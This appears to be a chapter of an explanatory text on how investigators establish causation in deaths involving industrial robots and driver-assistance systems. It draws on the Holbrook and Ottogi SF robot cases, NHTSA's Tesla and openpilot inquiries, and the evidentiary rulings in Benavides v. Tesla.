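OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors mostly apply two general rules. The guarding rule requires employers to keep people away from dangerous moving parts. For a robot, this usually means a fence whose gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the gate opens.

The lockout rule covers people who service machines. Before starting work, each of them must shut off the machine's power, put a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can restore the power, and check that the machine will not start. The rule exempts minor, routine adjustments during production if the employer protects workers in another effective way. Employers and inspectors can disagree about whether clearing a jam is minor.

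Some robot maintenance can't follow the lockout rule throughout, because a technician may need power to move the arm or watch a fault recur. For this work, robots have a hand-held control with a switch that the technician must keep half pressed. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it hard stops the arm, and in the usual manual mode the arm can't move faster than 250 millimeters (about 10 inches) a second.

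### Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died on July 7, 2015, on a trailer hitch assembly line in Ionia, Michigan. The fullest public account is *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in her husband's suit against the company that built the line. The court drew on sworn testimony, an accident report and the state inspectors' file.

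The line had six enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped while the other zones kept running, and its walls rose so that robots in neighboring zones could not reach in. The worker then opened the door and put a lock on it to keep it from closing.

Both sides agreed on the most likely sequence of events. A robot in zone 150 reached over the lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a welded hitch. The hitch was out of line, and the robot got stuck. Holbrook shut down zone 150 and went in, but the wall could not rise because the robot was lying across it. To free the robot, she needed to be in zone 140. She should have walked around to that zone's own door, but she climbed over the wall, which stood only 37 inches above a platform on her side. Zone 140 therefore stayed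 on, and the wall on its far side, next to zone 130, stayed down.

Robots in zone 130 put new hitches into zone 140 whenever sensors there registered an empty fixture. The sensors could register a fixture as empty if the hitch in it had shifted by four millimeters, which seems to have happened after Holbrook moved the stuck robot out of the way. The court wrote that a robot from zone 130 then apparently reached in with a new hitch and crushed her head against the one already there, but that it was "not clear exactly what happened".

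Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* reported the husband's original claim that the robot had malfunctioned. According to the court, the robot probably did what its program required after a sensor sent it a wrong signal. The more important flaw was how the line's designers had combined the sensors, the low wall and a program that stopped only one zone at a time. A different program would very probably have saved the woman. Within hours of her death, the line had a new program that shut down all the zones involved whenever anyone opened a door.

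State inspectors proposed fining her employer $7,000 and said a lockout device could have halted the machine when she entered, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. But if the court's account is right, a lock on the door of zone 150, which she had shut down, would not have stopped the robots in zones 130 and 140. She would have been safe if she had entered through zone 140's door, because opening it would have stopped that zone and kept the neighboring robots out. A lock would have protected her against someone closing the door behind her.

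Her reason for being there also had financial consequences. According to a 2020 opinion in the same case from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, her employer stopped paying workers' compensation in 2016, claiming that she had acted outside the scope of her employment. It later settled for $125,000. Freeing stuck robots seems to have been her job, since she maintained the welding robots, but the route she took broke the rules. The court found no explanation for why she took it.

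### Reconstructing why a robot moved

To explain a robot's movement, investigators start with its controller, the computer that drives the arm. Before anyone restarts the machine, they photograph the arm where it stopped and copy the controller's memory, because logs often have limited space and overwrite old entries. They also need the program that was running at the time. An employer has good reason to change a dangerous program immediately, as happened in Ionia, but then nobody can test the old version unless someone has kept a copy.

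The event log usually lists the times of alarms, starts, stops, resets and changes of mode. On an assembly line, a separate computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) coordinates the robots and may have its own log. If it does, investigators have to match the two clocks, as they do with the modules in a car. They also have to be sure which robot hit the victim. A judge released one robot maker from the Holbrook suit in 2019 because none of its machines had been involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

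The robot's program shows what signal it was waiting for. A motionless robot may have no power, may have stopped because of a fault, or may be ready to move as soon as a signal arrives, and it can look the same in each case. If it is waiting for a signal, a worker can start it by fixing whatever kept the signal from arriving. For instance, wiping dirt off a sensor may cause it to register a part for the robot to pick up. Layne describes a death in which someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim.

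Investigators then test the interlocks. They open each gate to see whether the robot stops, and look for signs that someone had bypassed a switch, such as a magnet taped over it. They also need to know which machines each switch stops, because a robot can kill someone even when every interlock works as designed, as may have happened in Ionia.

The hand-held control normally has a key that selects automatic or manual operation. If the key was on automatic while someone was inside the fence, the robot could have moved at full speed. If it was on manual and the victim's injuries suggest a fast impact, investigators have to look for a fault in the speed limit, or for a manual mode that allows higher speeds. Rescuers may have turned the key since, so a logged change of mode is better evidence than the key's position when investigators arrive. The key also sets the mode of only one robot. Holbrook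 needed the control for the stuck robot in zone 150, but that control did not operate the robot that killed her.

If the robot's power switch was padlocked off and the key was in the victim's pocket, the arm probably moved because of stored energy, such as compressed air or its own weight. If there was no lock, almost any other explanation remains possible.

Finally, investigators ask why the person was in the cell, the fenced area around the robot. Work orders and messages may show who sent the person there. Colleagues can describe how people usually cleared the same fault, and the log may show that the line had stopped a dozen times that shift. If everyone took the shortcut that killed the victim, investigators have more reason to blame the design or the management. The company that built the Ionia line said nobody had reported workers climbing the walls, but the court found that the company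 had foreseen the possibility.

### Robots that restarted

Investigators often need only part of this reconstruction to show that an employer broke the law. On June 18, 2016, 20-year-old Regina Elsea and three colleagues entered a robot cell at an auto-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, to clear a sensor fault. The robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2016). OSHA cited her employer, Ajin USA, for 23 violations and classified 19 of them as egregious and willful. It also cited two staffing agencies and proposed penalties totaling about $2.6 million for the three companies.

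"Restarted abruptly" doesn't explain why the robot moved. The cause may have been a signal from the sensor the workers were trying to fix, a colleague at the controls or a fault in the robot. OSHA did not need to know which, because cutting the power and locking the switch off would have prevented a restart in all three cases. The failure to lock out the robot is therefore a convincing but-for cause even if investigators never learn why the robot moved.

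Ajin, the employer, pleaded guilty to a charge related to the death, and a federal court ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. An independent commission later affirmed OSHA's citations (U.S. Department of Labor, 2023).

If inspectors stop at the missing padlock, any design flaw that made the robot restart remains in every other robot of that model. Federal law also gives OSHA only six months from a violation to issue a citation, which discourages long technical inquiries. OSHA announced the Ajin citations in December 2016, just inside the limit.

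NIOSH's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) program takes an approach closer to the NTSB's, because it aims to prevent similar deaths. Its staff investigated their first robot death in 1984, when a worker entered a die-casting robot's cell without shutting off the power and the arm hit him. But the program and its state partners investigate only a small share of workplace deaths, and they first have to identify which ones involved robots. In Washington State, investigators search injury records for keywords and read reports from state inspectors to find these cases, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*.

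In some deaths, it is easier to explain why the robot moved than why the person was in its path. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an OSHA summary reproduced by The Machine Record, a site that collects such cases, describes an example. On March 29, 2018, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and asked the operator to restart them to check the repair. The worker watched two full cycles without trouble. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and it came down on the worker's head. The robot was running as the worker had requested, and nothing in the controller could show why the worker stepped forward.

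### Two deaths in Goseong

Two palletizing robots, which stack goods for shipping, have killed workers in Goseong, a county in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. In November 2023, a robotics company's employee was checking the sensor of a robot that stacked boxes of peppers at a vegetable-packing plant. According to press reports, the robot's arm grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. Many news outlets said in their headlines that the robot had mistaken him for a box.

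That explanation may be right that the sensor registered his body as something to pick up. The reports said a sensor problem had already delayed a test of the robot by two days. But the robot would not have gripped him if its power had been off, so investigators also had to ask why the arm could move while he was checking it, and who had decided that.

The other death happened at a factory of Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. On September 21, 2026, a robot crushed the upper body of a contractor's employee in his forties. According to a company disclosure in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), he and a colleague had gone in to inspect a fault. The colleague came out and pressed the reset button, believing the other man had come out too.

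News reports differ on what he was doing. 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, wrote that the workers had been told to leave after the repair and that he had stayed to tidy products on a pallet. In that case, the repair had finished and nobody checked that the cell was empty. If he was still inspecting the robot, his colleague restarted it in the middle of a repair. Which account is correct matters for assessing how his employer organized the work.

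He died four days later, after back surgery. Ottogi said he developed sepsis and acute kidney failure during treatment. If these were complications of his injuries or the surgery, cause-of-death investigators would still normally trace his death to the robot.

최 (2026) reported for the broadcaster KNN, in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, that South Korea's labor ministry found nobody had locked out the robot. The ministry also found that the man's regular job was driving a forklift, not maintaining robots. Police and the ministry were investigating how he ended up working on one. His own padlock on the power switch would have prevented the restart, so the missing lockout is a strong but-for cause. But a forklift driver may not have known he needed a padlock, which gives investigators reason to look at whoever sent him in.

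### What the robot standard requires

To prevent this kind of mistake, machine-safety standards call for a reset button outside the danger zone, placed so that the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. Where part of the cell is out of sight, designers can add sensors that detect people and block the restart. An investigator in Goseong would therefore want to stand at the reset button and find out what the colleague could see.

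ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the complete installation, including fences, interlocks and the machines around the robot. The division matters after a death like Holbrook's, where the danger came from how the builder had connected the robots.

The 2025 revision, the first since 2011, states which safety functions a robot needs and how reliably each must work. The earlier edition had only implied many of these requirements. The revision also sorts robots into two classes by how much harm they can do, adds cybersecurity requirements, and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including limits on the force and pressure of contact. After an accident, investigators can compare the robot with each of these requirements.

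Regulators and courts may use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though it is not a law. A robot that fully meets ISO 10218 may still leave a poor record of an accident. The standard is meant to prevent injuries, and it does not list the data a robot must save, as the rules for event data recorders in cars do.

### A black box for robots

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, have proposed a standard recorder for robots, which they call an "ethical black box" after aircraft flight recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for it. The box is a device or software that securely stores the robot's sensor readings, its motor actions and the decisions its control system made. The draft covers social robots,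 which interact with people. Investigators could use the record after near misses as well as accidents.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried the idea in a staged accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. One volunteer wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the upper body, while others acted out the scene. Volunteer investigators interviewed the "victim" and the witnesses, then compared their accounts with the black box's data to decide what had happened, why, and what changes would prevent it from happening again.

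Unlike in a real accident, the organizers of a staged one know what happened and can check the investigators' answer. But a single exercise with role-players mainly lets investigators practice the method. A stronger test would be to stage the same accident for two groups of investigators, give only one group the recorder's data, and compare how often each group reaches the right answer.

The design would also need changes for a factory. In Ionia, a log of the fixture sensors' signals could have shown whether they wrongly registered an empty fixture. But the PLC coordinated the line, so a recorder attached to the robot that killed Holbrook might have stored only the command to load a new hitch. The recorder would have to cover the whole line to show where the mistake began.

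At Ottogi SF, a recorder could have timed the reset to within a fraction of a second, but nobody disputes that the colleague pressed the button. The missing fact was that a man was still inside the cell. A recorder could have stored that only if the cell had a sensor that detected people, and that sensor could have blocked the restart.

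## What can many deaths show that one cannot?

OSHA could fault Ajin for the missing padlocks without asking whether other robots of the same model would restart in the same way. NHTSA has to answer that sort of question about cars, and one crash rarely settles it. A driver who hits a parked fire engine with Autopilot on may have trusted the system too much, or may be someone who looks at a phone in any car. If dozens of drivers do the same thing on different roads, one driver's habits don't explain much of the pattern.

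Sometimes one event is nearly enough to show a pattern, especially when every car in a fleet runs the same software and has no driver. In 2025 a Waymo robotaxi drove past a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA reasoned that the fleet had very probably done this before, because it had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. The agency later identified many similar reports.

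Many reports can also fail to reveal a defect if they don't share a cause. In December 2026, NHTSA denied a petition about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. It found no evidence that the alleged electronics flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, 2026). The severity of the incidents matters too. NHTSA closed an inquiry into a Tesla remote-driving feature in April 2026 because the incidents were few and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

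### How NHTSA built the Autopilot case

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a number of crashes at emergency scenes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, in June 2022. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes. They studied video, event data recorders and logs in depth for the 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

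They then set aside 489 crashes, about half, and sorted the rest into three patterns.

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little data | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
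| Set aside: Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |

Dropping cases with poor data can bias a result, since the worst crashes may destroy the most evidence. That doesn't seem to have happened here, at least for deaths, because about 3% of the crashes with too little data were fatal, the same share as in the whole set. Excluding crashes that were the other driver's fault is more questionable. At Williston and Delray Beach, the NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to yield as the first cause, but it also found that Autopilot contributed to both crashes. A strict rule about fault could have removed such crashes.

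All 13 fatal crashes in the three patterns, which killed 14 people, were in the largest group. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the group's crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in eight. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

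These figures are strong evidence that the drivers weren't watching, but they don't show that Autopilot was the reason, because people driving by hand also hit things they should have seen. NHTSA therefore also based its argument for a defect on Autopilot's design. Many of these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. When the agency compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems, it called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak driver monitoring with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving.

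One of the crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y on a rural highway hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path. It was much like the crash that killed Joshua Brown at Williston seven years earlier, which makes a persistent weakness in the design a better explanation than driver inattention alone. An investigator looking only at Warrenton might have blamed just the driver.

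In December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, stating that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and, in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had played an "apparent role". NHTSA didn't say that Autopilot caused each of these crashes, and it didn't need to show that to reach a finding about two million cars.

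### Whether the recall worked

On the day it closed the case, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the new software. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered, the warnings to the driver began no differently in updated cars than in cars without the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

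The tests are better evidence than the crash count. In the last year of its review, NHTSA placed 216 crashes in the three patterns, or about 18 a month. At that pace, the four and a half months after the recall would have produced about 80. The count was only 20, but owners received the update at different times and reports were probably still coming in, so the drop doesn't show that the fix worked either. To tell whether it did, NHTSA would have needed to know how many miles the updated cars drove before and after the update.

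By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update in 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A completion rate measures how many cars received a remedy, not whether the remedy changed anything. In its recall over school buses, for example, Waymo finished updating its software on November 17, 2025, but NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after that date, and opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026.

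### Full Self-Driving and openpilot

NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving in fog, glare and dust is based on far fewer crashes. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 with four crashes and had nine, one of them fatal, when it raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, if NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall.

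NHTSA picked these crashes for their poor visibility, so the fact that visibility was poor in all of them is not a finding. The useful finding is that, in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either did not recognize that its cameras' view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Because the file covers only crashes, it can't include foggy drives on which the software warned the driver in time and no crash followed.

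In July 2026 NHTSA was still gathering evidence. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until August 12 to answer 24 requests, including one for the crash reduction Tesla expected from each update and the actual reduction. A separate inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations committed with the software on.

The newest of these investigations involves a Comma.ai device that owners install themselves to run openpilot, open-source software that steers, brakes and accelerates many ordinary cars. On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 30,000 devices after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

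Pooling is harder here because the cars may not all have been running the same software. Comma reported that the device in one fatal crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, appeared to have been running a third party's version of openpilot. The crash can be pooled with the others if the third party had not changed how openpilot handles stopped cars, but otherwise it is weak evidence about Comma's own software. NHTSA would have to compare the two versions' code to find out.

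### From a rate to a case

Suppose investigators do have good rates. They can then estimate how likely it is that the system caused a particular crash. Let RR, the relative rate, be the crash rate with the system divided by the rate without it. The probability of causation is

PC = (RR − 1)/RR

The formula comes from counting crashes. If drivers would have had 100 crashes over a certain distance without the system, and had 150 with it, RR is 1.5 and 50 of the 150 crashes are extra. A crash picked at random from the 150 has a 50/150, or 33%, chance of being an extra one. If they had 200 crashes with the system, RR is 2 and the chance is 100/200, or 50%. When RR is above 2, the system is more likely than not to have caused a crash picked at random.

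The formula holds only if the two groups of miles are alike in everything except the system, the system never prevents a crash that would otherwise have happened, and the crash in question is typical of the pool.

The second condition almost never holds for driver assistance, which brakes for some hazards and misses others. If the system prevents 40 of the 100 crashes that would have happened without it and causes 60 new ones, there are 120 crashes, so RR is 1.2 and the formula gives 17%. But the system caused half of the 120. When the other two conditions hold, the formula gives a minimum, and the true probability may be much higher.

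Lawyers and engineers object most often to the third condition, because an average over many crashes may not fit the one being investigated. For example, a system might triple crashes on roads with cross traffic, from 50 to 150, and leave them at 50 on freeways. Crashes would double overall, so the formula would give 50% for every crash, but the right figure would be 67% on the roads with cross traffic and zero on the freeways.

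Investigators can narrow the pool to crashes on the same kind of road, at similar speeds and in similar light. This helps until too few crashes remain for a reliable estimate. If they expected six crashes and found nine, RR is 1.5. But because of chance, a count of nine is compatible with a true average from about four to 17, so RR could be between 0.7 and 2.8, and the formula could give any answer from zero to about 65%.

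Evidence from the crash itself should therefore outweigh the average. If the log shows that the driver had switched the system off a minute earlier, the 50% from the pool is almost irrelevant. Rerunning the crash in simulation can also make the average almost irrelevant. The average matters most when the car kept no useful record, because it may then be the only evidence investigators have.

### Crashes per mile of what?

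NHTSA's files give crash counts, not crash rates. Openpilot's five crashes among 30,000 devices come to one for every 6,000, while Full Self-Driving's nine among 3.2 million cars come to one for every 356,000. That 60-fold difference doesn't measure relative danger, because the Openpilot inquiry counts crashes into stopped or slow vehicles and the Full Self-Driving inquiry counts only crashes in poor visibility. Autopilot's 211 collisions with something in the car's path, or one for every 9,600 cars, are a closer match to Openpilot's crashes. Even that comparison ignores how long each product had been on the road and how many miles its owners drove with it on.

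Knowing the miles driven isn't enough, because drivers use these systems mostly on easy roads. In the invented figures below, the system makes every road 50% more dangerous. Drivers cover 90% of their assisted miles on freeways, but only 30% of their manual miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Freeways | City streets | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| With the system | 1.5 | 6 | 1.95 |

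The last column makes the system look 37% safer. A company could publish it without a single false number.

Driver age distorts comparisons in the same way. Teenagers crash far more often per mile than their parents do, and few of them buy new cars with driver assistance, so a comparison with the national average makes the software look safer than it is. Comparing the same drivers with the system on and off removes that problem, but the results may still be skewed if people tend to switch it on when they are tired or the road is dull.

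Unreported crashes can distort the RR. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mostly notify the company only when an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. If investigators miss the same share of crashes with and without the system, the ratio doesn't change. If they hear about 90% of crashes with the system and 45% of those without it, two equal rates will look like an RR of 2, and the system will seem to have caused half the crashes that happened while it was on. The RR can instead come out too low if a company counts a crash as manual because Autopilot disengaged half a second earlier. In the Full Self-Driving inquiry, NHTSA counts any crash in which the software was on within the previous 15 seconds.

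For these reasons NHTSA declined to base its Autopilot finding on a simple comparison of crash counts. In its July 2026 request, it asked Tesla for monthly miles by model and driving mode, which would let it calculate crash rates. But it asked for the type of road only for the crashes, not for the miles. Unless Tesla volunteers more, the agency still won't be able to calculate a rate for each kind of road, or for driving in fog.

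### Safer on average

If a driver-assistance system halves deaths, from 100 to 50 over the same miles, the formula gives a meaningless probability of causation of −100%. The system could still have caused some of the 50 deaths while preventing more than 50 others.

Death rates can't show that a system caused no deaths. If 50 people died with the system and 100 would have died without it, the system may have prevented 50 deaths and caused none, prevented 60 and caused 10, or prevented all 100 and caused 50 others. Only evidence from individual crashes can distinguish these cases. For example, Autopilot steered Walter Huang's car out of its lane and toward a barrier, regardless of how it affected other drivers that year.

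A good average safety record is a reason to keep a system on the road while engineers repair it. Withdrawing a system that prevented 60 deaths and caused 10 would result in 50 more deaths over the same distance. For the same reason, one death that a machine plainly caused isn't enough to show that people would be better off without the machine.

A net saving of lives doesn't excuse leaving a known fault alone. Once engineers can remove the fault and keep the benefit, the system should be compared with its repaired version, and the 10 deaths count as much as they would if the system had never saved anyone. Early airbags saved far more people than they killed, but those killed included children and short drivers sitting close to the steering wheel. Manufacturers made airbags inflate less violently without anyone first having to prove that they were dangerous on average.

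## How sure must investigators be, and what happens to their findings in court?

In the invented case of the man standing in the road, about 52% of attentive drivers would have stopped in time. Suppose the actual driver was looking at a phone. A civil jury and a criminal jury could then reach different answers on whether the driver caused the man's death. A civil jury asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so 52% is just enough. A criminal jury has to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts put no number on that phrase, but many lawyers think of it as about 90%, so at 52% the jury should acquit.

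The NTSB has no such threshold. Congress asks it for a "probable cause" without defining how probable the cause must be, and the Board's members vote on the wording. The agency shows its confidence mainly through its choice of words. It found that methamphetamine had "possibly" affected Elaine Herzberg's decision to cross the road in Tempe, and that the Philadelphia driver had probably been using a phone. A looser standard suits its work because a wrong finding may lead a carmaker to redesign an alert that was already good enough, while a wrong criminal verdict may send an innocent person to prison.

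Even the civil standard can be hard to apply, because a claim about a machine's design usually depends on several steps. A family might argue that a stricter driver monitor would have shut off the automation, that the driver would then have watched the road, and that he would then have stopped in time. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Jurors who judged each step separately could accept all three and find for the family on a claim that is probably false.

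### The crash in Key Largo

A federal jury in Miami had to judge a chain of this kind in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited its speed to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, but he drove straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured.

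The evidence against McGee was very strong. He told the 911 operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. He also testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to respond to stop signs.

Much of the evidence against Tesla came from the car's log. In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off for the rest of a drive because he had ignored repeated warnings. He could get it back by pulling over and shifting into park, then drive, which took him two and a half minutes on average. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash, and one more chime would have caused another. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on the road where he crashed.

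The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot gave up control 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert. By then the car was about 150 feet from the Tahoe, and it would have needed about 160 feet to stop even if it had braked immediately at 0.8 g.

An earlier warning might have prevented the crash. The car detected the stop sign when it was 201 feet ahead. If the Tahoe stood 56 feet beyond the traffic light, as in a later re-creation by Tesla's expert, it was then about 340 feet from the car. A driver who reacted within 1.9 seconds and braked at 0.8 g would have stopped before reaching it. Most people looking ahead could react in that time, but it isn't much for someone reaching for the floor. A realistic warning might also have come later, since an alarm isn't needed for every stop sign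 a car detects.

### The data Tesla said it could not find

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla and settled a separate suit against McGee. During the Tesla case, the company said it could not find the car's crash data. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains that Autopilot's computer at the time normally uploaded such data to Tesla's servers and then marked the car's own copy for deletion.

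The plaintiffs turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from wrecked Teslas. He found the data within minutes in a forensic copy of the computer's contents, according to the *Washington Post* account that FlowingData (2025) quotes. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the file moments after the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, *The Spokesman-Review* reported.

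This doesn't prove that Tesla hid the data, since the company may have searched its own servers badly. Either way, the plaintiffs would have been missing the same data. Federal procedure gives them limited help when electronic evidence is truly lost. A judge can tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it, which outsiders can rarely prove.

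### What jurors may hear from the NTSB

The plaintiffs also wanted to show jurors the NTSB's report on the 2016 Williston crash, which had criticized Autopilot's design. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), prohibits the use of any part of an NTSB report in a suit for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". The plaintiffs argued that the ban covers only suits over the crash that the report investigated.

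Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) that the "matter" could be a suspected design defect as well as an accident. She also refused to let the plaintiffs pick out the factual passages. She relied on another court's explanation that Congress wanted the NTSB to write freely about safety, and that people who could use its reports in court would try to influence what it wrote. That worry is realistic because the party system lets a manufacturer that expects a lawsuit help the NTSB assemble the facts.

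Courts do admit the factual reports of individual investigators. In a damages suit over the Tempe crash, jurors could have learned from the *Vehicle Automation Report* how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, but they could not have learned that the Board blamed Uber's safety culture. The statute's wording covers only civil suits for damages, so a criminal court would have to apply the ordinary rules of evidence.

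The bar can leave jurors less well informed than the judge. Bloom had counted the NTSB's findings among the good grounds for one expert's opinion on driver monitoring, but she later ruled that witnesses could not rely on the Board's reports when testifying about other crashes. She also wrote in the *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) that one driver in an earlier crash, apparently the man who died at Williston, had been watching a movie, although the Board had concluded that it could not determine why he was inattentive.

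NHTSA's reports have no such protection. Bloom at first excluded evidence of the 211 Autopilot collisions the agency had identified with something in the car's path, because the plaintiffs had not given basic details such as the dates and models. A week later she admitted those from before the Key Largo crash, but only as evidence that Tesla knew of a problem. She also let the plaintiffs describe three earlier crashes individually, at Williston, Delray Beach and Kanagawa, Japan. Tesla objected that none of those drivers had been pressing the accelerator or had their hands on the wheel. Bloom ruled that jurors could decide how much the differences mattered.

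### How judges screen experts

People who blame a complex machine usually need an expert to explain what went wrong. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) reports the case of a woman who said a malfunctioning screen made her lose control of her Tesla. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case before trial because her only evidence was her own testimony.

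Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert is qualified, the method is reliable and the testimony will help the jury. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field generally accepts it. They don't decide whether the expert is right. An opponent who thinks a sound method has produced a wrong answer is supposed to show this by cross-examination.

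Bloom's rulings suggest how much latitude this leaves. One of the plaintiffs' experts, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, argued that McGee would have been driving by hand if Tesla had suspended Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. Tesla replied that such suspensions would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether one would have been in force that night. Bloom called Tesla's argument persuasive but still admitted Moore's opinion. She thought McGee would either have behaved better to keep Autopilot or have kept losing it. He might also have crashed between suspensions, though that seems less likely because he had roughly one strikeout per commute.

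Moore supported his opinion with what he called an empirical study, which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly a study, but held that an engineer may rely on experience. She excluded his opinions that Tesla trained its customers badly and that "beta" software was risky, because he did not explain what better training would have included or why the software was risky.

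The plaintiffs' other main expert, Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have picked up his phone without Autopilot. This was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' argument. The strikeouts show how often he ignored Autopilot's warnings, but the car kept no such count when he drove by hand, so the log can't show that he paid more attention then.

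Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tried to show that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash. He tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo in three stages. In the first, the cars approached the back of a dummy vehicle at 25 mph in daylight. In the second, they approached the side of a vehicle at about 60 mph at night, and the driver steered away at the last moment. The third stage re-created the junction with a matching Tahoe, road signs and a flashing light, and a robot drove the cars.

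Judges admit a re-creation only if its conditions are "substantially similar" to those of the accident. Bloom excluded Harrington's daylight tests and admitted the others. Harrington had left the cars' driver assistance off, on the theory that McGee's foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot. The two sides disagreed about whether it had, so Bloom left that question to the jury. The tests were relevant only to the claim that the car should have braked or warned McGee, not to whether Autopilot should have been available on that road.

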